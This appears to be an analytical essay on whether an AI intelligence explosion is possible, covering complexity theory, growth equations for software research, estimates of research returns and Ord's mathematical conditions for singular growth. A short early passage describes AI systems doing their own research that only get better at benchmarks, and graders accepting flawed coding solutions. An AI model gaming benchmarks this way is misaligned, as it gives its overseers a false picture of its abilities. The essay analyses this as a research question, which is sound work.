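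Testing delays improvements but doesn't prevent them, and smaller improvements take longer to test. Suppose the old system solves 50% of tasks and the new one 51%. For that difference to be twice the standard error, each system has to attempt about 20,000 separate tasks. If the new system solves 50.1%, the number rises to two million, so a gain one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as much testing to detect.

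More testing doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that this would happen if AI systems took over AI research inside an isolated data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The systems would appear to approach superintelligence, but they would only be getting better at benchmarks, and the gains would not carry over to the outside world.

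Reed starts from the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice. AI companies have plenty of material for practising programming, because the text of a program is the program itself, but for most other work they have only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He says that learning more from each example would not help where there are no relevant examples.

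He thinks simulated practice would not help either, because AI researchers cannot judge success at a task they do not yet understand, and because some of the information does not exist until people act. Customers, voters and opponents reveal what they want or will do only in response to what the AI system does. His best evidence comes from programming, where testing is comparatively easy. On SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

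One objection is that a superhuman learner could leave the data centre knowing little about the world and then learn the rest very quickly. Reed replies that researchers could not tell which learning method was best without testing them on a diverse set of real problems. That seems too strong, because a data centre can hold thousands of unfamiliar games, old scientific datasets with the results hidden, and records of past decisions whose outcomes are known. A method that learned all of these quickly would probably learn other things quickly too, although it might still do badly at negotiation or politics.

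Even if Reed is right, AI could keep improving itself within AI research, where many results are easy to score. He disputes that this would lead to superintelligence in every field. Chalmers calls this kind of problem a "correlation obstacle", in which the ability that improves itself does not improve the other abilities we care about. He answers that better designers need only be better at building systems with those other abilities. Reed thinks an isolated designer cannot do this, because it cannot tell whether it has succeeded. AI confined to a data centre would then fall short of superintelligence in every field, but Reed expects the world to reach it eventually through slow and expensive use of AI across the economy.

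### The argument from computational complexity

The obstacles described so far depend mostly on facts about minds and machines that nobody has measured. Complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, seems to offer a firmer argument that the next improvement can be out of reach.

The standard example is satisfiability. The problem is to decide whether any assignment of values to a formula's n true-or-false variables makes the formula true. Checking one assignment is quick, but there are 2ⁿ of them, and for 300 variables that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Satisfiability is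 NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, argues against Chalmers's idea of an extendible method, one that is easy to improve. His theorem is that no such method exists unless P = NP. His formal definition requires each round of improvement to produce a program that solves, in polynomial time, every solvable problem up to a certain size from an NP-complete class, and that size increases with each round.

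Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied to McDermott in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They agreed that P probably does not equal NP, but denied that this counts against an intelligence explosion. They argued that an explosion only requires a program to improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, who cannot solve all large NP-complete problems quickly either. McDermott accepted this reply when Muehlhauser sent it to him, but it does not address his other complaint, that Chalmers never showed that existing methods extend far enough.

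Theory and practice differ in a similar way for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1977), in *On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, studied programs that start with one route and keep switching to a better one nearby. They proved that, unless P = NP, any such program whose individual steps take polynomial time can end up with a route arbitrarily far from the best, so bad local peaks are unavoidable for some problems. But the proof concerns the worst possible lists of distances, and a delivery company can save a great deal of fuel with a route that is good but not the best.

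Even knowing whether another step exists can be hard. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* gives the example of a driver who has a three-hour route for eight errands and wants to know whether a shorter one exists. In general, that question is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. But the driver can confirm that a proposed route is shorter by adding up the times. The improvement is hard to find but easy to recognise, which is the reverse of Reed's problem.

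The essay also says that the question "requires exponential time", but nobody has proved this. Such claims often relied on the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It said that the worst-case time needed to solve satisfiability problems grows exponentially with the number of variables, n, roughly as 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0. The hypothesis is false (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). An OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm, announced on 26 October 2026, whose running time eventually grows more slowly than any such exponential.

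McDermott's theorem still holds, because its condition is P = NP and that question remains open. A running time can grow more slowly than every exponential but faster than every polynomial. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the refutation neither establishes that P equals NP nor provides a practical shortcut for every difficult problem.

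It does weaken a looser argument, that designing better minds gets exponentially harder and so the difficulty must soon outgrow any gain in intelligence. If a problem with n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling the available computing power lets a system handle only one more variable. If it took 2 to the power of √n steps (an illustration, not the speed of OpenAI's algorithm), a doubling would take the system from 100 variables to 121, and a later doubling from 10,000 to 10,201. The delay would still grow, but each doubling would add more variables than the last. Nobody has shown that designing minds resembles satisfiability.

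The new algorithm is not yet faster than exhaustive search on any problem that an AI system will actually meet. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that even its faster version tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. No computer could ever store such an input. Exhaustive search always finishes eventually, so complexity delays a solution rather than making it impossible in principle, but the delay on a large problem can be longer than the age of the universe.

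The refutation is also evidence about failure of takeoff. Researchers had relied on the hypothesis for more than two decades before an AI system found the algorithm that disproves it. People can evidently build systems that take some research steps they have not managed themselves. The refutation came in a field where success is unusually easy to confirm, which fits Reed's argument. OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Szeider still had to check that the formal statement expressed the intended result, and found that it did, though for a slightly weaker bound.

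## When improvements get harder to find

Even with no barrier ahead, each improvement may take more work than the last, because researchers tend to make the easy ones first. But a better system is also better at doing that work. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on whether the system's ability or the difficulty grows faster.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put this race into a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

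rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that a system or people put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so when it is high, a lot of effort achieves little.

If recalcitrance is constant and a system puts a fixed share of its intelligence into improving itself, its intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, objects that recalcitrance may rise with intelligence, since a system might pick the "low hanging fruit" first. If it rises in proportion, a system ten times as intelligent applies ten times the effort against ten times the recalcitrance, and gains intelligence no faster than before. Growth is then linear, and Benthall concludes that there would be no explosion.

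Even if recalcitrance grows with the square of intelligence, intelligence keeps rising with the square root of time, which is very slow but has no upper limit. Growth is faster than exponential only if the ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance rises more than proportionally with intelligence. *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence first doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its original level after 17.9 months, and would be infinite by month 18.

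Benthall also argues that some kinds of recalcitrance eventually become infinite. A system can't improve on a probability it has calculated exactly, or run faster than its hardware allows. It could still make better predictions with better data, but it would have to collect that data from the outside world. These limits would stop a system that had nearly reached them, but we can infer little from them about one that is still far away. Benthall accepts that the argument is not decisive.

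Bostrom expected AI to be easy to improve around the human level, partly because a human-level system could quickly read the whole internet and its developers could buy it much more hardware. Grace replied that developers would probably have used both sources of improvement before reaching human-level AI, and that each works only once. She seems to have been right about reading, since developers have already relied heavily on internet text. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect that after 2028 the supply will no longer grow fast enough to sustain even the present pace of AI progress.

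Grace also showed how weak a feedback loop can be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives about 0.05% sooner. A better product adds much optimization power only if it does much of the work of improving itself.

Bostrom gave no units for optimization power or recalcitrance, so nobody can measure the ratio. Economists have a similar equation with quantities they can estimate.

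### The growth equation

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a hypothetical example of what the equation has to capture. An AI researcher writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two such researchers.

- If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months.
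- If the next two doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Were this to continue, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

Progress slows if each doubling needs more than twice as many papers as the last, because the number of researchers only doubles each time. If each doubling needs fewer than twice as many, progress accelerates even though ideas are still getting harder to find. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Ajeya Cotra's names for these outcomes, "fizzle" and "foom".

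The general equation comes from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, meaning how much AI capability or AI labour a fixed amount of computing power yields, and dA/dt is the rate at which it increases. The right-hand side has three parts:

- δ is a constant that sets the overall speed.
- L is the amount of research labour, and λ is the return to parallel effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it only 1.52 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
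- A^(1−β) describes how past progress affects further progress, and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size raises A by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A takes that team 1.41 times as long as the last.

While people do the research, L depends on how many of them companies hire. Once AI systems do all of it, L depends on A. Let C be the computing power that runs the AI researchers, and keep it fixed. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research labour, so L = C·A. Putting this into the equation gives

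dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β),

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β).

Because only A changes on the right-hand side, the growth rate rises as A grows if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is less than β. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

The condition for acceleration is usually written as r > 1, where r is the returns to software research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the equation, r equals λ/β because A^β grows in proportion to the running total of L^λ. When effort has been growing steadily, doubling it multiplies that total by about 2^λ, and so multiplies A by about 2^(λ/β). In the example with the papers, r is 0.63 in the first case and 1.71 in the second.

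Setting L equal to C·A assumes that AI does all the research, and that research needs nothing else that might run short. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion? (2025)* adds the condition that AI labour can substitute for computing power in research, which is disputed.

### Two cases

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 93% as long as the last (a factor of 2^(−0.1)). If instead λ is 0.5 and β is 0.6, r is 0.83 and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last. The table gives the total time as a multiple of the time the first doubling takes.

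| Doublings | Gain in software efficiency | Total time if r = 1.2 | Total time if r = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | About a thousandfold | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| 20 | About a millionfold | 11.2 | 41.8 |
| 30 | About a billionfold | 13.1 | 97.5 |
| Infinitely many | Unlimited | 14.9 | Never |

The first case is an explosion and the second a fizzle, but both produce a thousandfold gain. If the first doubling takes six months, that gain takes just under four years in the first case and about seven in the second. The difference becomes dramatic only later, when a billionfold gain takes six and a half years in one case and 49 in the other. (The infinite total also requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, as Ord points out.)

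Progress that eventually fizzles can also be very fast at first. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.7, λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency still grows about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

In these models, rising difficulty slows progress but never stops it. However large β is, dA/dt stays above zero, and A eventually passes every level. The delay can still be long enough to be a barrier in practice. If λ is 0.5 and β is 5, each doubling takes about 23 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the fifth would take around 131,000 years.

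So the equation assumes that the next improvement is always within reach, because it treats software efficiency as a smooth quantity that rises slightly with a little more work. On the car journey, this would mean a fuel station every few metres. An estimate of r can show whether the car would speed up on such a road, but it cannot rule out a 5,000 km gap between stations somewhere ahead.

### Chips, crops and drugs

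Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without throwing any fish back. The first fish caught are in shallow water and easy to fool. The remaining fish are shrewder and live deeper, so each catch takes longer.

Improvements have become harder to find in many fields. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied several of them in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). One of their main examples is Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years. Chip makers kept up that pace from 1971 to 2014 by putting far more people and money into research, even though research productivity, the progress that a given amount of research yields, fell eighteen-fold. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite Bloom's results, write that industries from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more research effort for steady growth.

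*Against the singularity hypothesis* gives further examples from other studies. Developed countries raised their inflation-adjusted spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. A billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s.

Thorstad doubts that AI researchers would escape this pattern. Research gets harder partly because there is more existing knowledge to master, and he grants that AI researchers would be better at this than people. But he argues that easy discoveries are scarce because of the problems themselves, regardless of who works on them.

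That seems right, and it is why β appears in the equation whether people or machines do the research. But it does not settle whether research effort grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. Between 1971 and 2014, hardware capacity doubled about 21 times at the pace of Moore's law. Research productivity fell eighteen-fold while that pace held steady, so effort rose about eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of capacity. Davidson's estimates of this ratio are about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for graphics chips, although Forethought warns that they may be somewhat too high.

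Ideas for chips thus became much harder to find, but the gains were large compared with the extra effort. The gains didn't cause an explosion, because better chips couldn't do chip designers' jobs, and people had to hire more researchers to supply the extra effort. If AI systems could do all the research, each gain would supply some of the effort needed for the next.

Thorstad also argues that even a slow fall in research productivity would become very large when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement. But the growth in AI labour compounds too. With r at 1.2 and λ at 0.6, a workforce of constant size would make progress at only 1/32 of its original rate after ten doublings. The AI workforce would have grown 1,024-fold by then, which speeds up research 64-fold, so progress would be twice as fast as at the start.

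### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates research, because a unit of labour counts the same in the equation whether it comes from a person or a machine. If software efficiency doubles every nine months while research effort doubles every year, r is about 1.3.

Eth and Davidson relied mainly on computer vision research by the research group Epoch AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated a median r of 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th-percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems.

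Eth and Davidson then used their judgement to adjust the figures. Methods for improving a model after its main training multiply the gains from better training, and accounting for them might raise r by up to a factor of two. Measures of efficiency also largely miss new capabilities, and accounting for those might double r again. This gave them a best guess of 1 to 4. But computing power had grown throughout the period, so researchers could run more experiments and try algorithms that work only at larger scales. To estimate r with hardware fixed, they reduced their guess to between 0.5 and 2.

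Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Chan and colleagues report that these central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last interval rules out a fizzle. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who had published in each field, which leaves out contributions from neighbouring fields.

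Chan and colleagues use the averages from that study, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, to calculate how fast an explosion might be. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes four and a half months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months. A λ above 1 is surprising, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Although r alone determines whether progress accelerates, λ also affects how sharply it does so. With the same r but a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

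Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return on research effort by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of effort, which includes both staff and computing power for experiments. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which gives a return of about 1. The result depends heavily on how efficiency is measured. They cite one estimate that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training at the largest scale, which would give a return of 0.8, and another that it grows tenfold a year for the whole development process, which would give 2.1. Effort is also getting harder to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

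The 15% threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' model follows from this return of 1. A threefold gain in software efficiency adds about seven points to their index of AI capabilities. For progress to sustain itself, those seven points must triple research effort, because it takes three times the effort to keep efficiency tripling. That requires a gain of about 15% per point, compounded. At the recent figure of 9% per point, seven points multiply research effort by only 1.9, so companies must make up the difference with more staff and chips.

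*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the most recent estimate, questions whether AI labour is simply C·A. It points out that the standard equation lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one. Under that equation, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

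Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the research output per unit of computing power on tasks that AI can do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. The tasks that AI cannot do limit the whole project. With his figure for how well tasks substitute for one another, AI that could do half of all research tasks would raise research capacity at most sixfold, even with unlimited AI labour, and AI that could do 90% of them would raise it at most about 370-fold. An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and faster progress in one cannot make up for progress that is too slow in the other.

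His estimate for efficiency, which corresponds to r, is 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), and his estimate for capability is 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. It occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Better data on the rate of efficiency progress would resolve more of the uncertainty than better data on everything else in the model combined.

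All these estimates may credit better software with some gains that came from more computing power, because the two improved together in the past. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large benefits at high computing power but much smaller ones at low. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also by Epoch AI, suggests that a handful of such changes may account for much of the measured gain, and that most software progress may come from better data. If so, r would be lower once computing power stopped growing. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training, and including them would raise r.

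The data cannot distinguish the two cases in the table, where r is 1.2 and 0.83, because the central estimates are so close to 1 and the ranges are so wide.

### Whether r can stay above 1

Thorstad's objection about sustained growth is harder to answer than his point about fishing. An explosion needs fast growth to continue for a long time, but many quantities grow quickly for a while and then level off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad argues that the claim that growth will be both fast and sustained is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, not just a few suggestive considerations.

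Supporters of the explosion argument accept that r must eventually fall. Forethought says that progress on fixed hardware will run into physical limits, as do Chan and colleagues. Some parts of AI software also have little room to improve. For example, if the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves half of the chip's possible speed, it can only get twice as fast.

A gradual fall would produce a temporary acceleration. Suppose λ stays at 0.6 while β starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.02 with each doubling. The doublings get shorter until the sixth, which takes 81% as long as the first. They then lengthen, and the twelfth takes as long as the first. By the end of the twelfth, software efficiency has grown about 4,000-fold, and it will keep growing, but more and more slowly.

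How much an explosion would achieve therefore depends on how far r stays above 1. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think the limit lies only slightly above the first systems that can automate AI research. Developers will probably train those systems with far more computation than a human brain uses in growing up, which suggests that AI could learn much more efficiently. This is a reason to expect many further improvements, but it does not show how r would change as they are made. The historical estimates cannot show that either, because they come from less capable systems.

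The equation may also fail when labour grows very fast. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year. The equation implies that infinite labour would produce infinite progress in a finite time, which is impossible because researchers have to solve some problems one after another.

### Felten's chess example

In a 2018 post for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, the computer scientist Ed Felten argued that returns might diminish much more steeply. The Elo ratings of chess programs, which measure playing strength, had risen in an almost straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of chess algorithms had grown exponentially.

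Felten asks what would happen if designing machines were like chess, with intelligence growing at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. By time T, intelligence would have grown roughly in proportion to T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. Starting from an intelligence of 10, a thousandfold gain would take about 330 times as long as the first doubling. Felten finds such diminishing returns very plausible for machine design, though he says we cannot know.

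In the growth equation, a nearly constant rate of improvement means that β is close to 1 + λ. In that case, if λ is at most 1, r is at most about a half, which is near the bottom of the ranges from AI research. Even in Felten's case, intelligence would still pass every level eventually, though with long delays.

The chess evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the shape of the curve depends on the scale. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time, which is odds of 1.8 to 1. At 400 points the odds are about 10 to 1, and at 800 points about 100 to 1. A steady rise in Elo rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. An explosion depends on how much faster a better system can produce the next improvement, which neither scale measures. Epoch's estimate of r for computer chess comes closer to measuring this. The estimate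 of 0.8 supports Felten's view that chess alone would fizzle, but with a much gentler slowdown than in his logarithmic case.

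## What must hold at every step and what only overall

Jones's growth equation cannot represent a barrier. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses a more general equation that can, because it lets the rate of improvement depend on the current level in any way. He derives two requirements for runaway growth. The first must hold at every level, so a single failure ends the process, while the second must hold only over the path as a whole.

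### Two conditions

Let A now stand for any measure of an AI system's ability, and let f(A) be the rate at which ability rises once it has reached A:

dA/dt = f(A)

Ord's positivity condition requires f(A) to be above zero at every level from the starting point upwards. This expresses mathematically the assumption that the next improvement is always within reach. If the next stretch is d units long and f never falls below some positive value m along it, the system crosses it in at most d/m units of time, which may be long but is finite. If f is zero along the stretch, the system gets no further, however fast it was improving before.

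The blow-up condition is about time. Crossing a tiny interval dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to a higher one is the integral of 1/f(A) between them. The condition is that this integral stays finite even when the climb never ends:

∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity, is finite.

If both conditions hold, A passes every finite level before a fixed date. Ord calls this singular growth, and the date is the singularity. He doubts that anyone in the field believes ability will become infinite. The usual claim is that such a curve could fit well over a large range of ability before some limit applies.

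The blow-up condition depends only on the total time, so fast progress at some levels can make up for slow progress at others, but not for a level where f is zero.

An intelligence explosion doesn't require singular growth. Ability has to rise only a finite distance, to whatever level counts as far above human, so f has to be positive at every level up to that one but not beyond it.

The condition is too strict in one respect, as Ord acknowledges. Because f depends only on A, a system that stops improving can never start again. In a richer model, the rate could also depend on the date, so a system could stall and still take off later. For example, a developer that has run out of ideas could resume progress when new chips arrive.

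### A barrier and a slow stretch

Suppose f(A) = A² and the system starts at level 1 at time 0. It then reaches level A at time 1 − 1/A, which is 0.5 for level 2, 0.9 for level 10 and 0.99 for level 100. It passes every finite level before time 1. Now suppose f changes only between levels 10 and 11.

| f between levels 10 and 11 | Time at level 10 | Time at level 11 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
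| A², as elsewhere | 0.9 | 0.91 | Passes every level before time 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 100.9 | Passes every level before time 101 |
| 0 | 0.9 | Never | Stays at level 10 |

The second row shows a delay. If the unit of time is a year, the delay lasts a century, after which the climb from level 11 to infinity takes about five weeks. Both conditions still hold, because the extra hundred years leave the total time finite. The third row shows a barrier, and the positivity condition fails there.

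Until time 0.9, the three systems have identical records, so no measurement of ability or speed could tell them apart. In all three, each doubling of ability quadruples the rate of improvement, which is a strongly increasing return. Ord concludes that measured returns over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless we make strong assumptions about the form of f. One such assumption is that f is a power law. An estimate of r above 1 implies singular growth only if the same law still holds at levels of ability that no system has reached.

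He still counts increasing returns as some evidence for an explosion and decreasing returns as some evidence against one. He also suggests looking at how the returns have been changing, and at how far and how quickly developers can shorten each round of improvement.

Real measurements are also noisy. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) model improvements that arrive at random moments, and calculate how many an observer must see to tell a steady stream from an accelerating one. If each improvement raises ability by 1%, and the stream speeds up at the pace that Chan and colleagues' central estimates imply, the formula gives about 130 improvements for a 5% risk of error. By then, ability has grown 3.6-fold. The calculation assumes that the observer knows the original rate exactly and sees every improvement as it arrives, which nobody watching an AI company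 can do. Even then, the observer would learn only that progress had been accelerating, not how f behaves at higher levels.

### Improvements without end that add up to little

A system can always have another improvement within reach and still improve only a limited amount in total, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that AI systems have mostly shown diminishing returns, with early gains coming easily and later ones with great difficulty. He imagines a system whose every gain is half the size of the one before. If it starts at 1 and first gains ½, it goes to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875, and never passes 2 even with infinitely many improvements.

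The limit depends on the first gain. A system that starts at 1 and first gains 50 would approach 101, because the gains in Walsh's series add up to twice the first one. The series therefore rules out growth without limit, but it doesn't show that the limit is low.

Walsh's example also shows that "the next improvement is always reachable" can mean either that the system can improve from every level it reaches, or that it could improve from every level, including those it never reaches. At level A, Walsh's system gains 1 − A/2 in the next round, which is ½ at level 1, ¼ at level 1.5, and zero at level 2. The system can improve from every level it reaches, but it never reaches level 2. Ord's positivity condition rules this case out because it applies to every level, and the gain at level 2 is zero. Anyone who defends Good's argument by saying that a machine can always build a slightly better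 machine has defended only the first, weaker claim, which Walsh's system satisfies.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) replies that shrinking gains can still add up to a total that grows without limit. His example is the harmonic series, in which the gains are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The third and fourth gains add up to more than ½, and so do the next four, the next eight and the next sixteen. Since this doubling can continue forever and each group adds more than ½, the total eventually passes any level.

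The total grows very slowly. The first thousand gains add up to about 7.5. Reaching 10 takes 12,367 gains, and reaching 20 takes about 272 million.

How slow this is depends on the units. If the gains are measured in doublings of ability, a thousand gains multiply ability about 180-fold, and 272 million multiply it a millionfold. The choice of scale doesn't affect whether growth has a ceiling, though, because a quantity grows without limit exactly when its logarithm does. Ord similarly points out that whether progress is faster than exponential often depends on the scale, but replacing a measure with its logarithm never creates or removes a singularity.

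Yampolskiy shows that shrinking gains need not limit growth, but he does not show that gains in AI shrink like 1/n rather than by half each time. The first few gains would not settle which pattern holds, since both series begin with a gain followed by one half as large. He also considers it just as possible that returns will not diminish at all, because a better system might make more important discoveries, but he gives no evidence for equal odds.

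### Generation time

In practice, developers train a system, use it to help build the next one, and wait for that one to be ready, so ability rises in steps. Ord shows that replacing the smooth rise assumed so far with steps has a large effect on the mathematics.

If f(A) = A² again, but the system adds its gain once a year, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, more than three million. A is finite at every date, whereas in the smooth version it became infinite after one year. The same is true for any f as long as the generation time, the time one round takes, stays fixed, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

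Ability's doubling time can be misleading here. In the fifth year ability rises 1,807-fold, which is almost 11 doublings, or one every 34 days on average. The doubling time will keep shrinking towards zero, but there is no singularity, because each generation still takes one year.

Steps can also carry a system over a barrier. The yearly sequence goes straight from 6 to 42, so the system would still reach 42 if f were zero between 10 and 11. In this version, f has to be positive only at the levels where the system lands. But the example assumes that a level-6 system can build a level-42 system directly. If it could build only a level-10 system, it would land on the barrier and stop improving.

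For rounds of varying length, Ord proves a theorem. Let Tₙ be the generation time of round n, and ΔAₙ the gain from it. Growth is singular if and only if

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. The proof is short. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. If the gains add up to a finite total, ability has a ceiling no matter how many rounds there are. If the times have a finite total and the gains an infinite one, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date and raise ability past every level.

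One long delay does not affect the theorem, because a finite total stays finite when one of its terms grows from a month to a century. With a barrier, however, some round never ends, so the later gains never arrive. Walsh's series fails the second condition. If his system halved its generation time each round, starting from two years, it would complete infinitely many improvements in four years but end up at level 2.

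Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases, and measuring time in years shows how extreme they are.

- In the first case round n takes 1/n years, and each round multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after just over two years it is a number with 620 digits. There is no singularity, because the generation times add up like the harmonic series and have no finite total.
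- In the second case round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and the gain is a mere 1/n. After two years A has risen by about 2. The generation times add up to about 100.6 years, so by then A has passed every finite level. A year before that date it has gained only about 461.

A singularity, then, results mainly from the shrinking generation time. The gains don't have to grow, and may even shrink, provided they don't shrink too fast.

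### Solomonoff's doublings

In the simplest model with a shrinking generation time, which Yudkowsky gave in 1996, computing speed doubles after two years, then after one year, then after half a year, and so on. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. The model meets both of Ord's conditions, since the times add up to four years and the speed doubles without end. Using Chan and colleagues' estimates of the doubling times, Li and colleagues calculate a total of 19 months.

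The researchers don't have to double their speed every time. Suppose the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, so the speeds are 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on. Each improvement is smaller in percentage terms than the last. If the first round takes two years, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years. But if the nth generation is only n times as fast, the rounds take two years, one year, eight months, six months and so on, and the total is infinite.

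The original model, in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is more complicated. The cost of computing halves every four years while the research community stays at its human size, and falls proportionally faster as AI researchers join. The singularity comes sooner if people spend more on machines. If a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all human computer scientists have, the model reaches infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of the spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the singularity by only about 17 years because falling costs make up for the smaller budget.

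Solomonoff identified the continued fall in costs as the critical assumption. Costs had kept falling until then only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, first vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits. He saw several more on the way, but wrote of those not yet discovered that "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". His equations assume the positivity condition, and he acknowledged that he had no proof of it.

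### When generations cannot get shorter

If every round must take at least some minimum time, whether a minute or a year, the Zeno condition fails and singular growth is impossible. Li and colleagues study a different kind of model, in which improvements arrive continuously but take a fixed time to affect research. They find that any fixed delay, however short, also prevents the singularity.

If each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last, starting at two years, but none can take less than three months, the first four doublings still take 3.75 years. After that, speed doubles every three months, or grows 16-fold a year. At four years, when speed would have become infinite without the limit, it has doubled five times. At ten years it has doubled 29 times, a gain of more than 500 million-fold. If every doubling had taken two years, the gain over ten years would have been 32-fold.

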